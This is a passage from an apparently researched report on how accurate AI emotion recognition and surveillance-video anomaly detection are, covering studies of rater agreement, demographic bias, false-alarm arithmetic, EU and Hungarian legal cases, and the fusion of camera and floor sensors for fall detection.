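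The raters agreed moderately well with one another (alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.61), but their agreement with the customers averaged only 0.21. Of the messages that either the customer or a rater labelled angry, 23% were labelled angry by both. For annoyance the figure was 15%, and raters often labelled messages neutral when customers had labelled them annoyed. The customers were acting out a scenario, had no training in labelling and typed instead of speaking, so the gap on real phone calls could be smaller or larger. Still, a detector that matched these raters perfectly would have been a poor guide to how the customers said they felt.

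### The dispute over expressions

Psychologists disagree about how much an observer can tell from a person's expression. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on faces and found three problems with inferring emotion from them. Adults in the reviewed studies scowled less than about 30% of the time when they were angry. People also scowl when they aren't angry, for example when they are concentrating. Finally, the link between faces and feelings varies with the situation and the culture.

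If Barrett and colleagues are right, an AI system can become very good at detecting scowls but remain bad at detecting anger. More photographs labelled by viewers would not help, because the missing information isn't in the face. The system would need information about the situation and the person, and even then it might often be wrong.

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and others argue that expressions carry rich information, much of it shared between cultures, and that older studies missed it by sorting expressions into six basic emotions. In *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to analyze six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations everywhere, and 12 regions of the world shared about 70% of this pattern. Brooks, Tzirakis and colleagues did similar work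 on sighs, laughs and shrieks in *Deep Learning Reveals What Vocal Bursts Express in Different Cultures* (2023). The meanings people gave these sounds were 79% the same across five countries. On this view, a system with a finer emotional vocabulary and recordings from many countries should predict quite well what people will perceive in a voice or a face. Cowen has a commercial interest in the question because he founded Hume AI, which sells voice systems that respond to emotion.

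The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Cowen and Keltner's results are averages over millions of videos, and their network learned from human ratings, so the results show regularities in what people perceive. They don't show that a particular person felt the emotion the network assigned. *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) tested that link more directly by pooling studies that had measured both the face and the emotion. The expected expression accompanied the emotion in only a minority of cases, even when partial expressions counted. This evidence favours Barrett's position when a company wants to act on an individual caller or passer-by.

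### Acted and spontaneous emotion

Early systems learned mostly from actors, who make emotions easy to recognise. *A Performance Comparison of Eight Commercially Available Automatic Classifiers for Facial Affect Recognition* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested face-reading products on 937 videos of six emotions. Overall accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%, below that of human viewers. The two best products were nearly as accurate as people on posed expressions, but accuracy was lower on spontaneous ones.

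Accuracy drops similarly for voices. In *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021), Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers trained and tested one type of network on recordings of actors from the IEMOCAP dataset, and separately on recordings from a French emergency call centre. The network had to choose among four emotions, and its accuracy averaged 63% on the actors and 45.6% on the real callers. The four emotions were not identical in the two datasets, which may explain some of the difference.

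*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* reports that the challenge attracted 93 research teams and used MSP-Podcast to compare systems on spontaneous speech. *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system for naming emotions, which combined 14 models, most of which used both the sound and an automatic transcript. The system labelled 43.2% of the clips correctly, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight emotions. The labels are so uncertain that no system could have come near 100%, so this result is better than it looks, but it is still a weak basis for deciding how to treat an individual.

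Companies usually need to answer an easier question, such as whether a caller is frustrated. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, tested this on real calls between eye patients and an automated agent that checks on them after treatment. Most of the authors work for Ufonia, a London company, and the calls come from its internal records. Three people labelled 150 patient turns from six calls, choosing half that sounded frustrated and half that didn't. All three agreed on 78.5% of the turns, a much higher rate than raters reach with long lists of emotions.

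The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified these turns by sound with a balanced accuracy of 71%. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of frustrated and calm turns that a model gets right, so guessing gives 50%. On acted speech with turns of similar length, the model reached 79%. Poor sound on the phone line probably doesn't explain the gap, because when the researchers reduced the acted recordings to telephone quality, one model's score fell by one point and another's rose by three.

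About 59% of the real patients' turns were one or two words long, compared with 13% in the full acted collection. In two calls, patients answered similar questions with "Some of the time", and the labellers heard frustration in one answer but not the other.

### Whether models use the tone or only the words

A cascade can't tell those two patients apart because their transcripts are identical. A speech-to-speech model could tell them apart, but the 28 voice systems in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* mostly acted on the words. Several research teams have tried to find out why by keeping the words the same and changing the voice.

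*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken with different emotions. Five models that accept sound named the emotion correctly in 17–35% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Sarcasm was even harder, because the words suggested the wrong emotion. From sound alone, the models were right 36–39% of the time, no better than always choosing the most common emotion in the set (39%).

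*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) examined how models reply to emotional speech. A speaker might say that the city is planning a new mall near her house, and a good reply would congratulate her if she sounded happy or ask about her concerns if she sounded angry. An automatic judge, whose scores the researchers had compared with people's, rated the replies from 1 to 5.

| System | Average score |
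|---|---|
| Cascade that ignores tone | 3.18 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model | 3.40 |
| Google's Gemini | 3.55 |
| Kimi-Audio, before training | 2.35 |
| Kimi-Audio, after training | 4.38 |
| System told the speaker's true tone | 4.73 |

A score near 3 often meant one good reply and one bad one, because the model answered both versions the same way. The commercial models did only slightly better than a cascade that ignored tone, but training made a large difference. Yang and colleagues first trained Kimi-Audio, an openly available model, on examples of suitable replies, then rewarded it for replies that fitted both the words and the voice.

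The success of training suggests that the sound contains enough information and that models fail to use it. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, found direct evidence of this by examining the internal processing of open models. They used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, confused and whispered. A simple classifier given the models' internal values after they had processed the sound identified the style 82–85% of the time. When asked to describe the tone in words, three of the models were right only 20–54% of the time. One model described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including when the speaker was laughing.

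The best of the three, Qwen2.5-Omni, recognised 94% of whispers and 85% of laughing speech, but only 30% of sad and 4% of confused speech. Recognising sadness and confusion is more useful to a customer-service agent. The same model also did poorly on the patient calls in Michael and colleagues' study, where it was 13 points less accurate with sound than with a transcript.

Short answers are the hardest test, and many benchmarks omit them. Yang and colleagues, for example, removed real recordings of fewer than five words as unsuitable. Michael and colleagues' extended set of 714 turns from 30 calls contained 39 frustrated one-word answers. Each of the five models they tested flagged three or four of the 39 when given only transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23 when given the sound and told to listen to the delivery, but it also flagged 77 of the 278 one-word answers that were not frustrated.

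This ability depended on the instruction and the model. When the instruction didn't mention delivery, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 4 of the 39 instead of 23. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model from the same family, flagged 4 even when told to listen. Google has scheduled the 2.5 models for retirement, so after a routine upgrade, a clinic that relied on one of them could miss most of the short frustrated answers it now catches. A classifier trained on the clinic's own calls matched the best model overall but missed all 18 frustrated one-word answers in the 24 added calls.

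Some of the evidence about newer models is less discouraging. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) separates comparing the emotion in two recordings from naming the emotion in one, and reports that naming remains weak, especially with a long list of overlapping emotions. A service might therefore do better to compare a caller's voice with how she sounded a minute earlier than to classify it once, but the benchmark did not test this on customer calls.

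### Differences between speakers

An average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. People recognize emotion less accurately in unfamiliar voices. Scherer, Banse and Wallbott (2001), in *Emotion Inferences from Vocal Expression Correlate Across Languages and Cultures*, played meaningless sentences spoken by German actors to listeners in nine countries. Listeners chose the intended emotion 66% of the time overall, ranging from 74% in Germany to 52% in Indonesia. All the groups did better than chance, as Cowen and Keltner would expect, but a 22-point gap would matter in practice. A system trained on ratings from one country may have the same difficulty with speakers from other countries.

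Accuracy can also vary with sex and age. In *Gender De-Biasing in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2019), Gorrostieta, Lotfian and colleagues found that models were worse at estimating how agitated or calm a voice was for women than for men, and that a change in training reduced the difference. In *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (2021), Kim, Bryant and colleagues tested four commercial face-reading systems. All four were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on older adults, with little difference between men and women.

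Some errors also disadvantage particular groups. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran two commercial systems on official photographs of professional basketball players. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, and one rated Black players as angrier even when they were smiling to a similar degree. The products have changed since then, but a buyer would need to test them to know whether the difference remains. None of these studies isolated the effect of accent, which a phone company serving callers from many regions would need to know.

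### What happens to 1,000 callers

Suppose a company receives 1,000 calls, and 50 of the callers are angry. Its anger detector has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, which would be good by the standards of the studies above.

| | Flagged as angry | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Angry callers (50) | 40 | 10 |
| Calm callers (950) | about 143 | about 807 |

The detector flags about 183 callers, of whom 40 are angry and the rest calm, so its precision is about 22%. This example is not unusually pessimistic, because precision was also low on the patients' calls. In the 24 added calls, 6.7% of the one-word answers were frustrated, but Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 28.5% of the answers when told to listen to the delivery. Even if it had found every frustrated answer, fewer than a quarter of its flags could have been correct.

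Mistakes do little harm if a flag brings an employee to the line. If each unnecessary transfer takes five minutes, the 143 calm callers would use about 12 hours of staff time, or 18 minutes for each angry caller who gets help. That may be worthwhile if angry callers often have a serious problem that the agent can't fix. The ten angry callers the detector misses are no worse off than they would be without it, as long as they can still ask for a person.

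If a flag moves the caller down the queue, the 143 calm callers flagged by mistake wait longer. The 40 correct flags also do harm, because some of those callers are angry about something the company did, such as posting a bank card to the wrong house. A more accurate detector would spare the calm callers but still make the angry ones wait, so better accuracy can't make this use acceptable.

The stakes are even higher when the system sends a guard. If a camera system with the same error rates watched 1,000 visitors to a bank branch, it would send the guard to about 143 calm people and 40 angry ones. Most angry people are not dangerous. If one of the 40 intended violence, the guard would confront 182 others to reach that person, and some of those confrontations might cause the trouble the bank was trying to prevent.

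Differences between groups of callers add to the problem. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 35% for the fifth of callers whose way of speaking was rare in the training data and 10% for everyone else, which averages to 15%. That fifth would receive 67 of the 143 false flags. In the queue example, calm callers in that group would be three and a half times as likely as other calm callers to wait longer because of how they talk.

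The figures also assume one judgement per call. A detector that judges every turn has more chances to be wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 15% per turn and independent errors, about 80% of calm callers would be falsely flagged at least once in ten turns (1 − 0.85^10). The true share would probably be lower because errors on the same voice tend to repeat, but a company should find out whether a vendor's error rate is per turn or per call.

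### Uses and the law

In the best-known legal case, Hungary's data protection authority, the NAIH, fined a bank 250 million forints (then about €700,000) in February 2022 and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions. The bank's software had analysed recordings of customer-service calls for keywords and signs of emotion, and ranked dissatisfied customers so that employees could call them back, which is one of the milder uses of emotion recognition. The authority found that the bank had not properly told callers about the emotion analysis and had no valid legal basis for it, because it had relied on its legitimate business interests without adequately weighing them against the callers' rights. Customers who were called back may have benefited, but under European data protection law that did not justify analysing the other callers' voices.

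Network Rail, which runs much of Britain's railway, tested camera analysis at eight stations. Most of the trials concerned safety and crime, but documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and reported by *Wired* in June 2024, also described a system in which cameras near the ticket barriers photographed people's faces and Amazon's Rekognition software estimated their age, sex and emotion. According to the documents, the results could be used to measure passenger satisfaction and to increase income from advertising and shops.

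Amazon explains in its guidance for Rekognition that the emotion labels describe how a face looks, not what the person feels. This is close to Barrett's point, and it undermines the use of such labels to measure satisfaction. A passenger who frowns at the ticket barrier may be unhappy with the railway, or she may be looking for her ticket. Because the results were meant for statistics, a misreading would not have sent anyone to confront her, but the system still analysed passengers' faces, probably without their knowledge.

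The European Union's AI Act goes further than data protection law by banning AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act's preamble cites these systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, almost the same three weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues found. It also cites the imbalance of power in these settings, where an employee or a pupil can't easily refuse.

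That second reason explains why the ban treats employees and customers differently. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission gives the example of a call centre that uses voice recognition to track anger. The ban applies if the centre tracks its employees' anger, but not if it tracks its customers' anger, for instance to help employees cope with difficult calls. The software may be equally inaccurate in both cases, but customers don't depend on the call centre for their wages.

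A phone call contains both the customer's and the employee's voices, so a system that scores the whole recording also scores the employee. In the guidelines' example of cameras in a shop or bank, the business may look for suspicious customers only if it makes sure that the system doesn't track employees. By the same reasoning, a call centre would have to separate the two voices and score only the customer's. The safety exception is unlikely to help, because under the guidelines it is narrow and doesn't cover general monitoring of stress or burnout.

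The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which includes the sound of a voice but, according to the guidelines, not written text. It therefore seems not to cover a system that judges an employee's mood from a transcript alone. This legal distinction is close to the technical one between cascades and speech-to-speech models, although a transcript is poorer evidence than the voice when answers are short.

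The Act allows companies to use systems that read customers' emotions from their voices, but only under conditions. It classes these systems as high-risk, which requires human oversight, among other duties, and companies must tell people when they are exposed to one. Data protection law also applies, so a bank that did what the Hungarian bank did could receive the same fine, even though it would not break the Act's ban on emotion recognition.

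## Benchmarks of AI models on surveillance video

It is easier to check whether two people are fighting than whether one of them is angry, because anyone can replay the recording. Researchers have collected thousands of labelled videos to test video anomaly detection, the task of finding unusual or dangerous events in camera footage. Some small vision-language models miss nearly every event, while others wrongly flag half of the harmless videos. Rewording the question can change the results as much as switching models.

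### How researchers build and score the tests

Many researchers use UCF-Crime, a collection of 1,900 surveillance videos. Half show ordinary activity, and the rest show 13 kinds of event, including burglary, shoplifting, fights and road accidents. ShanghaiTech contains footage of 13 places on a campus. The Charlotte Anomaly Dataset (CHAD) has sharper pictures and a higher frame rate than ShanghaiTech.

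Every frame in ShanghaiTech and CHAD has a label, but most UCF-Crime labels apply to a whole video, and a video labelled "burglary" may show an empty street for much of its length. Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, checked one frame per second of 65 of the crime videos and could recognise the crime in only 2,342 of 5,909 frames (40%). When a test scores whole videos, a model can therefore get credit for a correct "yes" given for the wrong reason.

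The usual score is AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks anomalous frames above normal ones but does not determine when an operator should raise an alert. *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that AUC also treats each frame as a separate case. If a fight lasts 20 seconds, a detector that recognises only the last ten seconds gets the same credit as one that recognises only the first ten, even though the first detector's alert comes ten seconds later.

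Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, converted AUC into numbers of alerts, using detectors much simpler than a vision-language model. Each detector stored numerical codes for normal frames from one dataset and scored a new frame by its distance from the five most similar stored frames. When the training and test footage came from the same dataset, AUC averaged 0.70. Rashidi then used the test labels to set each detector's threshold so that it caught 90% of the anomalous frames. At these thresholds, the detectors flagged a median of about 26,400 frames, or 73%, in an hour of uneventful video at ten frames per second. Software that merged consecutive flagged frames into single alerts would report far fewer alerts, but it would not make a detector with that error rate usable.

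When the test footage came from a different dataset, AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Some of Rashidi's labels may be unreliable, because Rashidi counts 6% of the ShanghaiTech test frames as anomalous, whereas *Cerberus* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) counts 42%. However, a rerun without ShanghaiTech gave almost the same averages. Rashidi deliberately chose a plain detector, so a purpose-built one would probably do better.

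### Why "anomaly" depends on place and rule

A detector that has learned what is normal in one place may be wrong about another. Running, for example, is normal in a park but suspicious in a restricted area (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026, *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*). What is normal can also vary within one place. At a boxing match, a fight in the ring is normal but a fight in the audience is not (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*). For *CueBench*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested models on distinctions such as climbing a cliff with or without safety gear, and found existing vision-language models "still far from satisfactory".

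Other rules cannot be inferred by a model from general knowledge of crime or accidents. In Avenue, another campus dataset, walking towards or away from the camera counts as an anomaly, according to Zheng and colleagues. When they gave their system this rule in words, its AUC on Avenue rose from 86.4% to 88.7%.

Mumcu and colleagues tested three methods that rely on a language model's general idea of what is abnormal. On UCF-Crime, where the anomalies are mostly crimes and accidents, these methods had published AUCs of 0.80 to 0.85. On Street Scene, which shows a single street and counts jaywalking and illegal parking as anomalies, they scored 0.49 to 0.56. A fourth method, VERA, classified every frame as normal. Two methods that had learned from ordinary footage of the same street reached 0.67. One member of the team helped create Street Scene, but the drop is too large to dismiss for that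 reason.

Rashidi disagrees with Mumcu and colleagues about what makes a test realistic. Rashidi treats every camera in use as new, while Mumcu and colleagues argue that a surveillance camera usually watches one scene, so a system can learn what is normal there. If the owner can record ordinary footage before switching on the alerts, Rashidi's worst results are avoidable. Even on familiar cameras, both found average AUCs of only about 0.7, which leaves many false alarms.

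### Gemini on clips of one to three seconds

A model that needed only a written instruction would avoid the time it takes to record ordinary footage at every site. Yao and colleagues tested this approach with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They cut the ShanghaiTech and CHAD test videos into clips of one, two or three seconds, and the model labeled each clip 1 for anomalous or 0 for normal. A clip counted as anomalous if at least one of its frames did.

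The researchers wrote one prompt themselves and used ChatGPT and Gemini models to write 12 more, in short, medium and long versions. Every prompt had a general form, which asked about anomalous behaviour, and a specific form, which added the dataset's list of event types, such as fighting and theft. The table shows the best specific prompt for each dataset, the same prompt without the list, and the best general prompt.

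| Footage and prompt | Clip length | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, event types named | 3 s | 81% | 53% | 0.64 |
| ShanghaiTech, same prompt without them | 3 s | 100% | 4% | 0.09 |
| ShanghaiTech, best general prompt | 3 s | 82% | 18% | 0.29 |
| CHAD, event types named | 2 s | 90% | 34% | 0.48 |
| CHAD, same prompt without them | 2 s | 93% | 2% | 0.04 |
| CHAD, best general prompt | 1 s | 93% | 16% | 0.27 |

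With a general prompt, the model labeled almost every clip normal. On ShanghaiTech, it found fewer than 10% of the anomalous clips in 37 of the 39 combinations of general prompt and clip length. Naming the event types raised F1 from 0.09 to 0.64 for the most successful prompt. A fairer baseline is the 0.29 that another general prompt reached, and the gain from there is still large. Even with this gain, the model missed nearly half of the anomalous clips on ShanghaiTech and two-thirds on CHAD.

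Yao and colleagues conclude that the model can detect the events but is not confident enough to report them until the prompt names them. A simpler explanation may be that the model judges events by ordinary standards, since ShanghaiTech's anomalies include loitering, which looks like harmless walking. The list of event types would then have worked because it gave the model the rules of the place. An operator can write such a list, but it won't cover an event that nobody thought of.

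The exact wording of the prompt also affected the scores. A medium and a long prompt written by the same ChatGPT model scored 0.64 and 0.16 on ShanghaiTech, with the same list of event types and three-second clips. The medium prompt scored only 0.20 on CHAD, so a prompt tuned at one site could fail at another. The model answered only 1 or 0, so there was no numerical threshold, and the prompt's wording determined how readily it answered 1. Yao and colleagues chose the best prompts using the same clips that produced the scores, so the model would probably score below 0.64 on new footage.

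Longer clips helped on ShanghaiTech, where the best prompt's F1 rose from 0.49 with one-second clips to 0.64 with three-second clips. On CHAD, they made little difference or lowered the score. The comparison is imperfect because a longer clip is more likely to contain an anomalous frame, so clip length changes the proportion of anomalous clips as well as the amount of video the model gets.

The 81% precision depends on what share of the test clips are anomalous. If that share was 42%, as it is for the frames, the best prompt flagged about 9% of the normal clips. A camera produces 28,800 three-second clips a day, so at that rate the prompt would raise about 2,600 false alarms daily.

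Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model and older than the Gemini 3.8 models that other researchers have tested on voice. A stronger 2026 model may do much better, so these results are not an upper limit on what AI can do with surveillance video. They are more relevant to companies that choose a small model to monitor many cameras more cheaply.

### Small open models and their false alarms

Openly available models that run on a company's own hardware are also sensitive to prompts. In *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2025) had such models judge whole UCF-Crime videos, with the threshold fixed in advance at 0.5. The models received 32 evenly spaced frames from each long video. The basic prompt was two sentences long, while another listed six categories of event and gave 14 worked examples. The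 false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published recall and AUC.

| Model and prompt | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, basic | 96% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-4B, with examples | 79% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, basic | 87% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with examples | 30% | 0% |
| InternVL3-2B, basic | 34% | 8% |
| InternVL3-2B, with examples | 1% | 0% |
| InternVL3-2B after extra training | 86% | 2% |

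The longer prompt made all three models miss more events, whereas naming event types had helped Gemini. The list of events may explain part of this, because it included fights, shootings and car accidents but left out burglary, robbery and shoplifting, and property crimes make up 49 of the 140 anomalous test videos. These omissions can't account for a recall of 1%, however. Borodin and colleagues suggest that long prompts overwhelm small models.

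Extra training on UCF-Crime made the smallest model, InternVL3-2B, one of the best. It raised false alarms on two of 112 normal videos, a rate of 2%. Borodin and colleagues say the test set has 150 normal videos, but the small models' figures are consistent with 112 or fewer, so the models may not all have judged the same videos. The training and test videos came from the same collection and showed the same 13 kinds of event, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform on a new camera.

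Fights are easier to detect than crime in general. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on RWF-2000, a set of real videos with and without fights. Each model described the video, and a second program chose the label that the description supported best, without a threshold. Accuracy was 82–86%, and false-alarm rates ranged from 8.5% to 24.5%. A long video counted as correct if the model got any one section of it right, which inflates the accuracy figures. Benschop and colleagues judge the models promising for simple tasks such as detecting fights but not reliable enough to work without supervision.

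Cavasin and colleagues gave four models single video frames, sampled once per second, and asked questions such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" They compared the answers with their own labels for the 5,909 frames from crime videos. They also asked the models about all 13 kinds of crime in 50 normal videos, where every "yes" was a false alarm.

| Model | Recall | False alarms in crime videos | False alarms in normal videos |
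|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 0.07% |
| LLaVA | 41% | 18% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 17% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 42% |

The models that found more crimes also raised more false alarms, so choosing between them is much like choosing a threshold. The researchers added a confidence threshold to shorten the list of alerts for use in investigations. They set it separately for each model after seeing its answers, but it doesn't affect the rates in the table, which count every "yes".

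The two columns of false alarms differ greatly. The harmless frames in a crime video may show the same people moments before or after the crime, and even a person may find them ambiguous. Most of the questions about the normal videos concerned crimes that had little to do with the scene. A supplier could therefore quote a false-alarm rate of 6% or 0.07% for the same model, depending on which harmless footage it used. Even at the lower rate, a model checking one frame per second would raise about 60 false alarms per camera per day for each kind of crime.

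### Filters and knowledge of the site

Running a vision-language model on every frame is slow. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 8.5 seconds to process ten frames on one graphics processor, compared with 0.4 seconds for a conventional object detector. Some designers therefore run a fast filter first and pass only suspicious footage to the larger model. The larger model can correct the filter's false alarms if the designers allow it, but it cannot detect events the filter missed because it never receives that footage.

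Puech, Thuau and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on UCF-Crime in *Federated Binary Gating with Server-Side Vision-Language Inference for Surveillance Anomaly Classification*. A small network with a threshold fixed beforehand at 0.7 sent about half of the test videos to the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. It held back 29.3% of the anomalous videos and passed on a third of the normal ones. A more lenient rule, chosen using separate videos, held back 22.9% of the anomalous videos and passed on 40% of the normal ones.

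The second model could not correct these false alarms because of how the designers had prompted it. They told it that the footage had already been flagged as containing a criminal incident and instructed it to name one of four categories. It therefore had to give a label such as "Violence" or "PropertyCrime" to every normal video that got through the filter, about 50 of the 150. When Puech and colleagues ran the same model without the filter and allowed it to answer "normal", it recognised 95% of the normal videos. A second stage with that option might have cleared most of the false alarms, although it would probably have dismissed some real events too.

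*Cerberus*, a system by Zheng and colleagues, detects anomalies by comparing video with rules about what is normal at a site. Before use, a vision-language model describes ordinary footage from the site, and a language model turns the descriptions into these rules. During use, a fast model discards frames that fit the rules. Qwen2.5-VL-7B describes the remaining frames, and a third program compares each description with the rules and with 339 general action labels. The system reports an anomaly if a description is too far from the rules.

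With a predefined threshold, *Cerberus* had 89% precision and 48% recall on ShanghaiTech. Gemini, with its best prompt, had lower precision (81%) and slightly higher recall (53%), but the figures are only roughly comparable because Gemini judged clips and *Cerberus* judged frames. Learning a site's rules evidently doesn't prevent a system from missing events.

In *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B work out the context from the video itself instead of relying on site rules. Their system makes three separate judgements, about the setting, the objects and the order of events. In one UCF-Crime video, the model on its own mistook a sudden increase in brightness for an anomaly, but the judgement based on the setting, a car park at night with cars coming and going, was correct.

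The researchers tried three ways of combining the judgements on the 290 UCF-Crime test videos. Flagging a video when any one judgement was "abnormal" raised recall from 51% for the model on its own to 69%, but lowered precision from 100% to 93%. Requiring all three judgements to agree gave a recall of only 43%. The researchers reported every version on the test videos without choosing one in advance. Because the system infers what is normal from general knowledge, it lacks site-specific rules, such as a particular door being off limits after six.

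The model's performance on its own also depends heavily on the set-up. It detected 51% of the anomalous videos in the test by Kim and colleagues, but 87% with the basic prompt of Borodin and colleagues. Both teams used the same model and video collection, but their prompts and sampling differed, and they may not have scored the same videos. Sampling alone can cause a miss. In one failure that Kim and colleagues describe, none of the sampled frames contained the brief event, so all three judgements were wrong.

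### Invented details, appearance and camera position

A model can raise a correct alert but describe the event inaccurately. For example, it might correctly report a robbery but mention a gun that nobody was carrying, and the police would respond very differently. Tests that score labels or yes-or-no answers don't detect such errors. To measure them, someone has to check each statement in a description against the footage.

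Cavasin and colleagues' "hallucination index" measures how persistently a model answers "yes", not whether it makes up objects. InstructBLIP falsely reported a crime at least once in 62% of their combinations of normal video and question. A model that agrees so readily would be unreliable for checking an investigator's existing suspicions.

The systems from Benschop's and Zheng's teams make their final decision from a written description, so a gun invented in that description, or a detail left out of it, could influence the decision without any further check against the picture. When Zheng's team asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a vehicle was breaking the traffic rules at a stop sign, the model focused on the sign and a prominent car and missed a white car in the distance that was driving the wrong way.

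Privacy filters also affect error rates. On the fight videos, Benschop and colleagues found that blurring faces lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points and raised the false-alarm rate of all four models. The largest rise was from 20.5% to 31%. An operator who blurs faces to protect privacy may therefore mistakenly send guards to more passers-by. Replacing whole bodies with computer-generated ones lowered accuracy by 4 to 11 points, partly because the artificial bodies looked inconsistent. This raised the false-alarm rates of three models and lowered that of the fourth. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

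These filters change how people look but also distort the picture, so the results don't show whether the models make more mistakes about people with a particular skin tone or style of dress. Overall error rates can hide such differences, as studies of facial analysis products have shown. A direct test would need different people doing the same things in front of the same camera. Camera angle also needs a separate test. Rashidi's comparisons between datasets changed the angle, place and kinds of event at once, so they can't show how much of the drop came from the angle.

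### What short clips leave out

The crime videos in UCF-Crime last about two minutes on average, and each was chosen because it shows a crime or an accident. The scenes in UBnormal, which both Zheng's and Kim's teams used, are computer-generated. Yao and colleagues note that many video tests use trimmed or staged clips with clear views, whereas the people in surveillance footage are often small, partly hidden or in a crowd. A model with high recall on selected clips may therefore have lower recall on incidents at the edge of the frame.

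To measure false alarms, benchmarks mainly need more ordinary footage. Zheng and colleagues imitated a place where little happens by duplicating normal frames until only 1% of the frames were anomalous. Duplication is a reasonable way to measure speed, but it adds no new shadows, deliveries or stray dogs that could trigger false alarms. AUC stayed at 82.7% because it doesn't depend on the share of anomalous frames. But if *Cerberus* kept the recall and false-alarm rate it had on the original footage, its precision would fall from 89% to about 10%.

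ShanghaiTech's normal test frames would last about 16 minutes at 25 frames per second. If a detector raised no false alarms in that time, and false alarms occur independently, a tester could say with 95% confidence only that it would raise fewer than about 260 a day. To show that a camera raises fewer than one a day, the tester would need about three days of uneventful footage without a false alarm. Showing fewer than one a week would take about three weeks. The footage would also have to cover different conditions, because a detector that raises no false alarms in dry July weather may still raise them when headlights shine on wet tarmac in December.

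## Tests of combining cameras, microphones and other sensors

Headlights on wet tarmac may trigger a false alarm on a camera. A system that also uses a microphone could ignore the headlights because there is no sound of a fight, and it could detect a fight just outside the picture. Whether the extra sensor reduces errors depends on how the system combines the inputs and how often both sensors are wrong at the same time.

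### The arithmetic of two detectors

Suppose a video detector and a sound detector each have a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The system can raise an alarm only when both detectors report an event (the "both" rule) or when at least one does (the "either" rule). If the detectors' errors are independent, the "both" rule has a recall of 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and a false-alarm rate of 0.01% (0.01 × 0.01). The "either" rule misses an event only if both detectors miss it, so its recall is 99% (1 − 0.1 × 0.1), but its false-alarm rate is 1.99% (1 − 0.99 × 0.99).

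In practice, errors often coincide. The last two rows of the table assume that half of each detector's false alarms and half of its misses coincide with the other's.

| | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 1% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 81% | 0.01% |
| Either suffices, independent errors | 99% | 1.99% |
| Both must agree, half of errors shared | 85% | 0.5% |
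| Either suffices, half of errors shared | 95% | 1.5% |

Shared errors make the "both" rule's false-alarm rate fifty times as high as it would be if errors were independent. A car park system that examines a million clips a day would raise about 5,000 false alarms instead of 100.

Agreement between sensors doesn't prove that an event is real, because one problem can affect several sensors at once. Darkness affects two ordinary cameras equally, though not a thermal one. A crowd blocks the camera's view and drowns out voices. If the same AI model interprets both inputs, it may make the same mistake about each. People can also manipulate the inputs.

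*Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection* (Jacob, Saha and Sadeghi Esfahlani, 2026) tested a version of the "both" rule. Eight healthy volunteers performed 80 staged falls and 80 harmless actions, such as kneeling or lying down, in front of a camera and on a floor with load sensors.

| | Falls detected (of 80) | False alarms (in 80 harmless trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 75 | 11 |
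| Floor sensors alone | 67 | 5 |
| Combined | 72 | 2 |

If the errors were independent, about 0.7 joint false alarms would be expected (11 × 5 ÷ 80). The two that occurred are too few to prove that the errors were linked, but both occurred because a volunteer lay down so fast and hard that the movement and the impact resembled those of a fall.

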